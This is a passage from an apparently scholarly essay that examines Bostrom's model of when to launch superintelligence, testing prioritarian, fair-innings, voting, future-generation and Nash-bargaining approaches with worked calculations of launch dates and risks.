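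Bostrom considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, so the poor might have more years left than the rich and want a later launch. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average years remaining is much smaller among people now alive, but Bostrom says the poor still have fewer years left on average. This gives them a further reason to want an early launch.

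How far the date moves depends on whether the planner judges who is badly off by their prospects without superintelligence or with it. Bostrom uses their position without it, "in the default condition". If the planner weights people in inverse proportion to the 10, 40 and 60 years they have left, a year for the oldest group counts six times as much as a year for the youngest, and the launch comes in 1.9 years (own arithmetic). The sum of logarithms gives 4.7 years because it uses what each group could expect under the launch date being considered. This second approach is the usual form of prioritarianism, and it seems better here. A person who can expect another six hundred years is no longer badly off, and it would be odd to keep giving her priority for a misfortune that the launch is likely to remove.

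### Four measures of fortune

Both calculations assume that people with fewer years left are worse off. Bostrom discusses four ways the length of a life might affect how fortunate someone is, and not all of them support this assumption.

To compare them, suppose the people in the three groups are 70, 40 and 20 years old, so that they can all expect to reach 80 without superintelligence. For the first three measures in the table, each person's weight is inversely proportional to the number of years the measure counts. For the last, all years up to the age of 70 count equally and later years don't count (own arithmetic).

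| Measure of fortune | Who is worse off | Best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Years remaining | The old | 1.9 years |
| Years already lived | The young | 9.0 years |
| Total lifespan | Nobody | 5.9 years |
| A full life of about 70 years | The young | 14.1 years |

People with few years remaining might deserve priority because it is unfortunate to be close to illness and death. Another view gives priority to people who have lived fewer years, since older people have had more of the good things in life. Bostrom rejects this second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, which will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a therapy would let one of them live to 50. If years already lived were the right measure, the 10-year-old would have the stronger claim. Bostrom finds this implausible and thinks that their claims are equal, or that the 20-year-old's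 is perhaps stronger. He seems right that the 10-year-old has no special claim. Whoever gets the dose will live for 50 years instead of 30, and it hardly matters that one of them has already lived more of those years.

Total lifespan treats the two patients alike, and Bostrom thinks it captures whatever was attractive about counting the years already lived. But it is not obvious which generation it favours, because older people have already survived the dangers that kill some people young, while younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. Bostrom extrapolates recent progress in rich countries and suggests that people now aged about 80 have the shortest total life expectancy. Most people are younger than that, so the young would generally count as fortunate and get less weight, which would make the launch earlier. High infant mortality complicates the pattern in poor countries,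 and he leaves that case open. If people expected a breakthrough in life extension without superintelligence, those who would die before the breakthrough would be much less fortunate than those who would live to see it, which also favours an earlier launch.

This conclusion depends on the forecast of medical progress. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) compares people of different ages who face the same risk of death at each age. With no medical progress, the older person can expect to live to a greater age, because he has already survived some of the risky years. The paper proves that a prioritarian should then care more about reducing the younger person's risk of death, even if both people would gain equally.

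The last measure, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", treats dying before about 70 as bad but living well past that age as little better than reaching it. In the strict version used in the table, the 70-year-olds have nothing to gain or lose from a launch, and the other two groups wait until the risk is down to 11%. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the things that usually come with it, such as illness, pain, loneliness and the loss of independence. If superintelligence restored people's health and kept their friends alive, he sees no reason why life should stop being worth living 70 years after birth. This is convincing as a point about what is good for a person, but people can favour the young for a different reason, which doesn't depend on thinking that an old person's extra years are worth little.

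### The fair-innings argument

The philosopher John Harris argued in 1985 that everyone should have an equal chance of a "fair innings", a cricketing term for a decent turn at bat. Harris, as quoted by Adler and colleagues, called any life beyond that "the sort of bonus which may be canceled" when others need help to get that far. The economist Alan Williams brought the idea into health economics. According to *One and done?*, he held that dying in old age is a misfortune, while dying early is also a tragedy, and he called for "self-restraint by us elderly".

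Adler and colleagues discuss a case in which a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients, aged 20 and 70. Either would live another ten years in good health with the drug. The plain sum of benefits is the same whichever patient gets it, but on the fair-innings view the doctor should save the 20-year-old.

Many people share this intuition. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, cites a survey in which 94% of respondents would treat a 5-year-old before a 70-year-old, and 80% would treat a 35-year-old before a 60-year-old. Citizen panels described in *Access to novel drugs and therapeutics for children and youth* overwhelmingly wanted to put children before adults. Respondents in such surveys may have been thinking partly of the extra years a child would gain, but other studies have compared fair innings with rival principles. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives*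 reports that people's choices in hypothetical cases fitted fair innings better than they fitted priority for the most severely ill or for those who would lose the largest share of their remaining healthy life.

Experts are more divided. According to *Is Public Health Environmentally Sustainable?*, several scholars have argued that all the common principles of fair distribution, as usually interpreted, favour younger people. But *Systemising triage* found the fair-innings rule in only a few guidelines for rationing care during the COVID-19 pandemic. Australian and New Zealand intensive-care doctors used it to choose between patients with similar clinical priority, while Spain's health ministry rejected it as a violation of equal human dignity.

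In a footnote, Bostrom distinguishes fair innings, which is mainly about fairness between people, from the full cup, which is about how much an extra year is worth to one person. His reply to the full cup therefore doesn't answer fair innings. Harris could accept that a 70-year-old would love another thousand years and still say that nobody should endanger a 20-year-old to provide them.

The two-patient case doesn't refute fair innings either. Both patients would die at 30 without the therapy and at 50 with it, so a supporter of fair innings can agree with Bostrom that their claims are equal. In the drug case, one patient would have had 20 years of life without the drug and the other 70, so even a comparison of total lifespans favours the younger one.

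Bostrom could answer that a healthy 20-year-old, unlike the young patient in the drug case, will probably get a fair innings without any help. But then the launch is the main threat to their getting one. A launch in 5.9 years would have a 27% chance of killing the 20-year-old at about age 26. The 70-year-old would face the same risk but has already had a normal life.

A better reply starts from Bostrom's remark that a fair innings would presumably be longer if people normally lived to 500. After a successful launch, people would normally live for about 1,400 years. Someone who had died at 70 just before the launch would have had 5% of that, and someone who had died at 20 would have had 1.4%. By the new standard, both would have missed nearly all of a normal lifespan. This weakens the young person's special claim when the launch succeeds but some people die before it. It doesn't weaken the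 claim when the launch fails, because a 1,400-year life never becomes normal and the old standard still applies. Fair innings therefore remains a reason to wait for a lower risk, though a weaker one than the full cup would be.

Davies objects instead that age is a poor guide to how well someone's life has gone. He writes that if he died at 34, he would have had a better life than some people over 70, many of whom have suffered from poverty or discrimination. He draws on the philosopher Christine Overall, who defended radical life extension against the charge that it would favour people who had already had their share. She replied that many old people have never had much chance to enjoy life.

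This matters a great deal to a doctor choosing between two patients, but less to a planner who has to choose one date for everyone and can work with averages. Davies also makes an exception for children, because those who die in childhood are always among the worst off. That exception is relevant to the launch date because a failed launch would kill every child alive.

### Equal chances and equal outcomes

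So far, priority has mostly gone to people with poor prospects, but people with equal prospects can end up with very different lives. If a doctor tosses a coin to decide which of two patients gets the only dose of a drug, both have the same chance of survival, but one lives and the other dies. Suppose instead that the doctor has enough of an untested drug for both, and it is equally likely to cure both or kill both. Each patient still has a 50% chance of survival, but now their outcomes will be equal too.

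Peter Diamond, objecting to Harsanyi's theorem, defended the coin flip because it gives people equal chances. The economist Marc Fleurbaey instead proposed that a planner should judge each possible outcome, including how unequal it is, and then average those judgments.

A launch today resembles the untested drug, because each of the three groups can expect 700 years and either everybody survives or nobody does. Waiting creates inequality. If the launch were in 5.9 years, 45% of the oldest group would die of ordinary causes before it, compared with 14% of the middle group and 9% of the youngest (own arithmetic). If the launch then succeeded, those still alive could expect another 1,400 years. People who care about equality, whether of chances or of outcomes, and count only the years from now on therefore have a reason to want an earlier launch.

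If prioritarians count whole lives, the two concerns diverge, because a failed launch today would end some lives at 20 and others at 70. Adler and colleagues distinguish two versions of prioritarianism. The "ex ante" version applies g to each person's expected lifetime well-being. The "ex post" version applies g to the lifetime well-being each person ends up with in each possible outcome, then averages across those outcomes.

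For people aged 70, 40 and 20, using the logarithm of total lifespan, the ex ante version puts the launch 4.9 years away and the ex post version puts it 7.4 years away (own arithmetic). The plain sum gives 5.9 years. The ex post version gives the latest date because it is based on outcomes, and the worst outcomes are short lives, which only the young can still have. Priority for the worse off can therefore lengthen the wait even on the total-lifespan measure.

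If everyone were 20 and had 60 years left, the ex post version would put the launch 13.4 years away, although every one of them would expect to be better off with a launch in 12.7 years (own arithmetic). This happens because the ex post version gives extra weight to a possible early death, even when the person facing it thinks the risk is worth taking. That is hard to justify to adults who understand the risk, but easier to defend on behalf of children, who can't decide for themselves whether to take it.

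### Killing everyone or killing 97%

The difference between chances and outcomes also matters for the commenter's comparison between a 97% chance of killing everyone and the certain death of 97% of people. At about that risk, an immediate launch stops adding to the expected years of a person with 40 years left, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. The commenter suggested choosing the victims at random, so that everyone would have the same chances as in the launch, and in whole clusters, to keep families and friends together.

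The commenter argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future people should consider a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone worse than killing 97% of humanity, because the surviving 3% could have descendants, while a failed launch would leave nobody. Since killing 97% of humanity is clearly monstrous, the launch should be at least as bad. The same argument applies at lower risks. The commenter calculated that if the risk began at 50% and fell by only 5% a year, Bostrom's average person would still launch at a risk of 32%. In the three-group example, using the sum of logarithms to choose the date leads to a launch at a 30% risk, which corresponds to the certain death of 2.4 billion people (own arithmetic).

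Bostrom replied that the simplest model does not show what risk is acceptable. He added that a lottery would give people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes, and that some egalitarians care about outcomes too. The commenter did not think this undermined the argument.

Fleurbaey's approach shows how much difference it could make. Suppose that everyone is 30 and would otherwise live to 70. For each outcome, the planner calculates the lifespan that would be just as good if everyone had it, again using logarithms. The gamble on everyone's life is then worth an average of 72 years, slightly more than the 70 years people would have without a launch. The certain death of 97% is worth only 34 (own arithmetic). A planner who dislikes unequal outcomes can therefore accept the gamble and reject the killing without contradiction. Concern for future people still counts against the gamble, but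 it now has to outweigh a large difference rather than just break a tie.

Inequality is probably not the only thing that makes the second option monstrous, though, because somebody would also have to kill nearly eight billion people. Bostrom also replies that this may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. That reply is weaker when applied to the people who launch the system, because a developer who deployed superintelligence while believing that it had a 30% chance of killing everyone would be doing more than allowing something to happen.

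## Whose interests count

The launch date depends on whose interests count, whichever rule combines them. The three-group example included only adults who could vote and who didn't live in a country that another country's government had ignored. It also left out people not yet born.

### Children

About three in ten people in the world are under 18, and almost none of them can vote. Suppose children make up 30% of the population, each can expect another 70 years of life, and the three original adult groups share the other 70% equally. A child's best launch date is then 14.1 years away. If the launch happened today instead, each child would lose 328 expected years, more than a member of any adult group would lose. The table shows how counting children changes the date under four rules (own arithmetic).

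| Rule | Adults only | Adults and children |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9.4 years | 12.7 years |
| Sum of expected years | 5.9 years | 8.2 years |
| Sum of logarithms, which favours the worse off | 4.7 years | 6.3 years |
| Best date for the group with the fewest expected years | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |

The date chosen by vote moves furthest because the 10-year and 40-year groups together lose their majority. The last rule gives the same date as before because children are never the group with the fewest years.

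Bostrom's average person is slightly over 30, the median age of everyone alive, including children. The median adult is in their early forties. By Bostrom's method of subtracting age from global life expectancy, the median adult has about 31 years left and should want a launch in 7.4 years rather than the average person's 9.4 (own arithmetic). In countries where older people vote more often, the median voter is older still. A self-interested electorate would therefore choose an earlier date than Bostrom's average person.

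In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny suggested that parents should vote on behalf of their children. He was mainly interested in low birth rates, but the idea has since become a standard proposal for representing the young. The obvious objection is that parents may use the extra votes for themselves. Suppose all the parents in the example belong to the 40-year group. The launch stays at 9.4 years if they cast their children's votes for the date that suits the parents, but moves to 12.7 if they cast them for the children's best date.

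Parents may also care enough about their children to cast their own votes for the children's best date. The launch would then be in 12.7 years even without proxy votes, and adding those votes would move it to the children's best date, 14.1 years (own arithmetic). Childless voters could fairly complain that the children had been counted twice. Proxy votes work best when parents use their own votes for their own interests and the proxy votes for their children's, but nobody can check whether they do.

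### More weight for younger voters

Another proposal is to give younger adults more voting power than older ones, usually on the grounds that they will live with the results for longer. In 1998 the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs examined several ways of doing this, including taking the vote away from the elderly. The philosopher William MacAskill later suggested a scale on which the youngest adults' votes would count six times as much as the oldest's.

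If votes in the three-group example counted in proportion to voters' remaining years, the 60-year group would have a majority by itself and the launch would be in 12.7 years. But remaining years are a poor measure of what people have at stake, because a successful launch would give every survivor the same 1,400 years. If the launch moved from today to 12.7 years from now, each member of the 10-year group would lose 352 expected years, while each member of the 40-year group would gain 196 and each member of the 60-year group 296. The oldest voters have the most at stake in that choice, and weighting votes by these stakes would leave the launch at 9.4 years (own arithmetic).

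Defenders of age weights also point out that everyone is young once, so each person would have the same total voting power over a whole life. This argument works for elections, which happen every few years, but fails for a single vote on superintelligence, because a 70-year-old never had the chance to vote on the launch date at 20.

Giving young people extra weight might not delay the launch. In most of the polls described earlier, older people were more cautious about AI than younger people. If people voted as they answered pollsters, shifting power to young adults could lead to an earlier date.

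### One country's date for the world

Even if a country chose the date by a fair vote of its citizens, it would also be choosing for billions of foreigners. Differences in life expectancy between countries have a fairly small effect on the best date. For a country whose people have an average of 35 years left to live, the best launch date is 8.3 years away, and for one whose people have 45 years left, it is 10.3 years away (own arithmetic, assuming the usual launch risk of 50%, falling by 10% a year).

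How the benefits are divided matters much more. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country that leads AI development might gain more than other people, though he leaves the question out of his analysis. Suppose that country has 5% of the world's population, everyone has 40 years left, and only its citizens get the longer life. A planner acting for that country would launch in 9.4 years. Each foreigner would lose about 5.9 expected years and gain nothing. Foreigners would do best with no launch at all, and they would have enough votes to reject any launch in a worldwide vote.

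A planner who added up everyone's expected years would choose 13.5 years (own arithmetic), because the citizens' gains outweigh the losses of nineteen times as many foreigners. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to count foreigners' interests, and also a reason to doubt that gains and losses should simply be added across borders.

In the forum discussion of his paper, Bostrom observed that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. This seems true, but it does not justify exposing those people to a launch they had no say in.

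### People who do not exist yet

Future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With about 10 trillion stars and 10 billion people around each, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. On this estimate, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for each second that settlement is delayed.

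Bostrom advised utilitarians who count all possible people to put minimising existential risk ahead of speed. Existential risk is the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause last for years or decades. If the galaxies' resources would last a billion years, waiting ten million years would waste about 1% of them, so reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would be worth a delay of that length.

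In the launch model, a planner who followed this advice would wait about 169 years, until the launch risk was around one in 100 million (own arithmetic, assuming the future lasts a billion years and nothing else threatens it). By then, almost everybody now alive would have died.

However, the assumption that nothing else threatens humanity makes a large difference. Bostrom says in the 2026 paper that existential risk from other technologies looks set to increase, and that superintelligence might reduce it. If something else had a 0.1% chance each year of wiping out humanity before the launch, and a successful launch removed that danger, the same planner would wait 38 years. With a 1% yearly chance, the wait would be 17 years, only a little longer than the 14.1 that is best for a child alive today (own arithmetic). The impersonal view therefore favours a long delay only if the world is fairly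 safe in the meantime.

The person-affecting view leaves out most future people, for a reason Bostrom gave in a 2003 footnote. Even a policy that changes the world slightly changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg, so an early launch and a late one would lead to different sets of people. Almost all future people would exist under only one of the two dates, so they would not be better or worse off under one than under the other. Critics reply that it can still matter whether there are any future people at all.

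The 2003 paper already noted that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people now alive would die of old age before the benefits arrived, and so could not simply put safety first. The 2026 paper works out this trade-off in detail, so it is less of a reversal than some readers thought.

### The dispute over the 2026 paper

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Bostrom that the person-affecting view resembled the outlook of someone who doesn't want to die but is indifferent to killing other people. He called that outlook "deeply sociopathic" and thought it had no place in decisions for a whole society.

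Habryka asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned in the same way. He thought they would have gambled everything on tenuous hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Under Bostrom's formula, one chance in a thousand of living for 1,400 years would not have justified the gamble, because it is worth only 1.4 expected years, less than most people already had. But one chance in ten, worth 140 expected years, would have justified it, even if failure meant extinction (own arithmetic). Habryka's objection succeeds against that second gamble, because it would have carried a 90% chance that nobody alive today would ever exist, and this would not have counted as a loss under the formula.

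Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view might be one component of a more plausible mixed view. He described a moral parliament, in which each moral theory has delegates and the decision reflects all of them. He thought that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to study one part at a time. He added that real governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the present population, and they leave large debts to the next generation.

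Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone in the world became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, and was confident that almost any of them would call it a catastrophe. On a view that counts only the welfare of existing people, nothing would have gone wrong.

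Another commenter doubted that the public cares much about the distant future. The commenter argued that people are having fewer children, political debates are mostly about the living, and emissions keep rising despite decades of warnings. The commenter also cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way.

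This evidence shows that people give future generations limited weight, but Habryka's argument requires only that they have some. The infertility example is a good reason to reject the pure person-affecting view as a basis for policy. It doesn't show how large a sacrifice the living should make, and neither he nor Bostrom proposed a figure. Counting everyone equally would settle the matter by making the living almost irrelevant, since eight billion is less than a ten-trillionth of 10²³ people.

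The two also disagreed about presentation. Bostrom states his assumption near the beginning of the paper, but he also writes, without qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. Habryka thought readers would take this for an overall judgement. Häggström went further and called the statement of the assumption a kind of "deniability clause", because if critics complain that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can say they merely follow from a view he has not endorsed. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis now and leaving the impersonal one for later, when it may be too late. That is a fair complaint about priorities, but it doesn't affect the calculations.

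### Giving up a tenth

One reader rebuilt Bostrom's model to estimate how much a moderate concern for future people would change the results. The reader assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best date for Bostrom's average person is about eight months away and gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of about 11 years. The launch risk would then be about 6%, compared with nearly 19% after eight months (own arithmetic).

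The launch moved back by at least four years in every scenario the reader recalculated, and by 10 to 20 years in many. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the delay was at least 28 years in every scenario. The reader admitted that the method was crude. It fixes the size of the sacrifice in advance, regardless of whether each further year of waiting reduces the risk enough. In the scenarios with no safety progress, the sacrifice achieves nothing.

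Still, the recalculation shows that Bostrom's early dates depend on giving future people little or no weight. Near the best date for a living person, their expected years change slowly with the launch date, so waiting a little longer takes relatively few expected years from the living while making extinction noticeably less likely.

The small total loss from this delay would be shared very unevenly. In the three-group example, giving up a tenth of the total expected years would move the launch from 5.9 to 15.0 years and cut the launch risk from 27% to 10%. Each member of the 10-year group would lose 284 expected years, about half of what they had. Members of the 40-year group would lose 13 each, and those in the 60-year group would gain 58 (own arithmetic). The old would therefore make nearly all of the living's sacrifice for future generations.

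A planner could instead limit each group's loss to a tenth of what it could expect under its own best date, but no date would meet that condition. The 10-year group would lose more than a tenth with any launch later than 4.1 years from now, and the 60-year group would with any launch earlier than 4.4 years from now (own arithmetic). A population that wants to help future people by waiting has to decide how much it may ask of people who will die during the wait.

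### Should concern for relatives count?

People also care about others who are already alive. Bostrom expects concern for younger relatives and concern for older ones to roughly cancel out. He is less sure about friends, since very old people have often outlived theirs and very young people have not had time to make many. If the old get extra weight for being worse off, their concern for younger people gets extra weight too, which pushes the date slightly later.

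People's concern for one another can cancel out when the planner adds up everyone's interests. Suppose each member of the 10-year group cares about one member of the 60-year group as much as about themselves, and that person cares about them equally. The planner then counts both people's interests twice. If members of the 40-year group care about each other in the same way, everyone's interests count twice and the best date is still 5.9 years away. If only the 10-year group cared about the 60-year group, the best date would be 7.5 years away.

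The cancellation fails in a vote. A grandmother and grandchild who care about each other as much as themselves want the same date, 4.2 years from now, because their combined interests are the same. The 10-year and 60-year groups would then form a majority, and the launch would move from 9.4 years to 4.2 (own arithmetic). The median usually doesn't reflect how much the oldest voters have at stake, but here it does because their grandchildren take those stakes into account when they vote.

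Some theorists think such concerns should not enter the calculation. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished between personal preferences, about one's own life, and external preferences, about what other people should get. In one example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences, each swimmer benefits from both his own preference and theirs, which Dworkin called a form of double counting. Harsanyi also came to exclude external preferences, because otherwise a person with many friends would count for more than a person with few.

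If people's concern for their loved ones also counts, some people could count for much more than others. A child whose two parents and four grandparents each cared half as much about the child's life as about their own would count as four people, while an orphan or a dying patient without a family would count as one. It is hard to see why being loved should give someone's interests more weight in choosing the launch date.

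One reply is that what happens to our relatives is part of how well our own lives go. A grandmother who loses her grandchild suffers a loss that a planner would miss by counting only her years of life. But if anything, this reply favours an earlier launch. A failed launch would kill everyone at once and leave nobody to grieve, whereas people who die while the world waits leave behind relatives who might live for centuries without them.

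A better reason to count external preferences is respect for what people want. Häggström calls it paternalistic to tell people that they are confused about their preferences and would really want what Bostrom's analysis recommends. A planner who ignores the grandmother's wish to wait doesn't go quite that far, but still chooses her date on grounds she rejects. Dworkin could answer that her freedom to act on her wishes in her own life doesn't mean they should count in choosing a date for everyone.

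The double-counting objection applies only when the person someone cares about is already in the calculation. If children have no votes, a parent who votes for a later launch is the only one representing them. Similarly, if a planner counts only the living, future people matter only through the wishes of people alive now. A rule could therefore count concern for future people but leave out concern for relatives whose interests it already includes. The grandmother would then have no extra influence on her adult grandchild's behalf, but her wish for humanity to survive would still count in favour of waiting.

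## Bargaining and compensation

Groups that want different launch dates could negotiate until they all accept one. They would not need someone to count ballots, as in voting, or a planner, as in adding up years. The date would depend heavily on what would happen if the talks failed.

### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two people who can both gain by cooperating but prefer different terms. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully aware of each other's preferences. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists four conditions that Nash placed on their agreement. For launch dates, they would be:

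- Pareto optimality. The agreed date is Pareto-efficient.
- Symmetry. Parties whose situations are interchangeable gain equally.
- Scale invariance. Measuring one party's expected life in months instead of years makes no difference to the date.
- Contraction independence. If the parties would agree on 2035 when every date is possible, they still agree on it after some of the other dates become impossible.

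Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. His proof rescales the two people's utilities so that each gains 1 at that agreement. No possible agreement then gives them a combined gain of more than 2. All the possible agreements fit inside a larger, symmetric set with the same limit, and in that set the first two conditions require a gain of 1 each. By contraction independence, the agreement that gives each person 1 must also be the solution for the original set.

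The rule extends to any number of parties. For the three-group example, it maximises

(E₁(t) − d₁) × (E₂(t) − d₂) × (E₃(t) − d₃)

where E is a group's expected years of life with a launch at time t, and d is what the group can expect if the talks fail.

If failure to agree means that nobody ever launches, the groups fall back on 10, 40 and 60 years. The product of their gains above these fallbacks is highest for a launch in 4.8 years, at a risk of 30% (own arithmetic). Adding up logarithms gave a similar date, 4.7 years, because maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The two methods differ only in that the bargainers count gains above their fallback.

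If failure to agree means an immediate launch, every group has a fallback of 700 expected years. The 10-year group would gain only nine months over that even at its best date, and it would reject any delay longer than about eight months. The product of the groups' gains is highest for a launch in about half a year, when the risk is still 48%. The 40-year and 60-year groups then gain 26 and 29 expected years, and the 10-year group gains about seven months (own arithmetic).

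### Why the fallback matters so much

Kıbrıs points out that an agreement needs everybody's consent, but any party can bring about the fallback alone by refusing. If the fallback is no launch, each member of the 10-year group would lose about 600 expected years by refusing, so the group accepts a long delay. If the fallback is a launch today, the group loses almost nothing by refusing.

Other bargaining rules are just as sensitive to the fallback. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) gives a different set of four conditions that also leads to a unique solution for two people. Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to contraction independence and replaced it with a condition that Nash's rule can violate. Under this condition, a person should not end up worse off when more agreements become possible and the best result the other person could hope for stays the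 same.

Their rule gives each party the same share of the most it could gain from any deal the others would accept. With more than two parties, exactly equal shares may mean passing up a gain that would leave nobody worse off, a problem that economists trace to Roth's *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* (1979). Kıbrıs's version makes the smallest share as large as possible. If failure to agree means no launch, the result is 4.3 years, which gives the 10-year and 60-year groups 89% of their maximum gains and the 40-year group 94%.

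Kıbrıs also describes an egalitarian rule that equalizes the parties' gains, measured here in years, as far as possible. The table shows the launch date under each of the three rules (own calculations).

| If the talks fail | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch today | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| No launch ever | 4.8 years | 4.3 years | 0.8 years |
| Launch in 20 years | 10.4 years | 9.8 years | 12.7 years |

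The egalitarian rule gives quite different dates from the other two rules because only it compares one group's years with another's. But under each rule, changing the fallback can move the launch by more than nine years.

If the default date is already efficient, negotiation won't change it. Suppose a treaty sets the launch for 9.4 years from now unless everyone agrees to change it. Any other date would make at least one group worse off, and that group would refuse. The same is true of every default from 0.3 to 12.7 years, so whoever set the default would have chosen the launch date.

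The groups may not know what would happen if bargaining broke down. If they thought an immediate launch and no launch were equally likely, Nash's rule would give 4.1 years (own arithmetic), much closer to the result when a breakdown would mean no launch. A 50% chance of losing the longer life is enough to make the 10-year group cooperative.

The result also depends on how the population is divided into parties. When failure to agree means no launch, Nash's date would move from 4.8 to 6.0 years if the 60-year group sent two delegations with the same interests, or to 3.2 years if the 10-year group did (own arithmetic). Economists can correct for this by giving the parties different bargaining weights, but someone has to choose the weights.

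Fear of a breakdown can also weaken a party. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff that the candidate wants to keep high. Nash's rule sets the tariff halfway up the range if both sides are neutral about risk, but only a third of the way up if the candidate is more risk-averse. Each side therefore has a reason to appear bolder than it is. This result doesn't carry over directly to a launch, because every launch date is itself a gamble and caution also affects which date a group wants.

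Bargaining has a deeper problem as a guide to what is fair. Nash assumed that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. That assumption fails here because one developer could impose a launch on everybody, and a sufficiently powerful government could impose a ban. Before the talks began, people who wanted an early date would therefore have a reason to help a laboratory get ready to launch, and people who wanted a late one would have a reason to prepare to enforce a ban. Each side would improve its bargaining position by making the other side's fallback worse, and the agreed date would partly depend on which side had done this better (own argument).

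### Could the winners pay the losers?

Nash also considered bargainers who can pay each other. If money is worth about the same to both of them, they choose the deal with the largest total gain and use payments to split that gain equally. If the three groups could trade expected years of life like money, they would launch in 5.9 years, the date with the largest total. Everyone should then end up 98 years better off than with an immediate launch. This would require each member of the 10-year group to receive 226 expected years, 91 from a member of the 40-year group and 135 from a member of the 60-year group (own arithmetic).

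People can't transfer years of life to one another, but economists often ask only whether compensation would be possible in principle. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, a change passes if the winners gain enough to fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never compensate them. Counted in years of life, moving the launch from today to 5.9 years from now passes easily. Each member of the 10-year group loses 128 expected years, while members of the other two groups gain 189 and 234.

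The test is awkward to apply here because it works only if some payment would make up for the loss. Of the people in the 10-year group, 45% would die before a launch in 5.9 years, another 15% would die in the launch, and 40% would survive it. Money promised for after the launch would reach only the survivors. Someone who cared only about expected value might still accept the promise if it made life after the launch about 23% better (own arithmetic), but those who died waiting would get nothing. If superintelligence made everybody rich, extra money might not improve life by that much.

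Compensating people for an earlier launch has the opposite problem. Launching in 5.9 years rather than 12.7 gives each member of the 60-year group 62 fewer expected years, because the earlier launch is more dangerous. Nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation after a failed launch, so the payment would have to come before the launch, and the recipients might have only 5.9 years to enjoy it.

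The Kaldor-Hicks test may also favour whatever date people already expect. If the launch were due today, some dying patients would refuse any sum to delay it, and if it were due in 12.7 years, some young people would refuse any sum to bring it forward. Both changes would fail the test, so the expected date would stand, as an efficient fallback does in bargaining (own argument).

### What people could offer during a delay

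Better care is the most obvious offer to people who may die waiting, but it would make up for only a small part of the 128 expected years that a member of the 10-year group stands to lose. Such a person can expect to live through about 4.5 of the 5.9 years of delay. Most of the elderly hospital patients mentioned earlier valued a year in excellent health no more than 9% above a year in their current health. At that rate, excellent health throughout the 4.5 years would be worth no more than about five extra months of life (own arithmetic). Good care is still worth providing for its own sake.

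Governments could also pay the families of people who die during the delay. This would benefit the dying only if they care about their heirs, and the heirs would find the money most useful before the launch. The delay already does more for the heirs than a bequest could. If a grandmother values each year of her grandchild's life at least 55% as much as a year of her own, his 234 extra years make up for the 128 she loses (own arithmetic). A dying person with no family would benefit from neither the payment nor a relative's extra years.

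Priority for treatment might be worth more than money. The model assumes that every survivor gets the longer life immediately, but new therapies might take years to reach everyone. After a launch in 5.9 years, a member of the 10-year group would gain about 54 expected years by being treated one year sooner. A member of the 60-year group would lose about 15 by waiting one year longer (own arithmetic). Even a firm promise of priority would not help people who died before the launch.

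### Making the wait less deadly

People could instead reduce deaths during the wait. Suppose doctors immediately halved the 10-year group's mortality hazard, from 0.1 to 0.05 a year, and everyone else's stayed the same. The table shows the effect (own arithmetic).

| | Hazard of 0.1 | Hazard of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Best date for the sickest group | 0.3 years | 4.3 years |
| Longest delay it prefers to a launch today | 8 months | 10.5 years |
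| Nash's date if failure means a launch today | 0.5 years | 6.2 years |
| Nash's date if failure means no launch | 4.8 years | 7.9 years |
| Date with the largest total of expected years | 5.9 years | 8.2 years |

With the lower hazard, the two fallbacks lead to dates less than two years apart, so it matters less who can threaten which fallback. Even a 10% cut in the hazard would move the group's best date from 0.3 to 0.9 years and let the group accept a delay of up to 1.8 years.

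In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy because the rate stays constant with age. Real death rates rise steeply with age, so halving them would add fewer years. The treatment would also have to arrive within about two years to change the group's best launch date. If it arrived in year 5, the group would still want a launch in 0.3 years, because by then the launch risk would be low enough that its members would no longer gain by waiting. Even a treatment that cut their death rate by 90% in year 5 would leave them almost indifferent between launching in four months and launching in 17 years (own arithmetic). A later treatment would still reduce what they lost if other people insisted on waiting.

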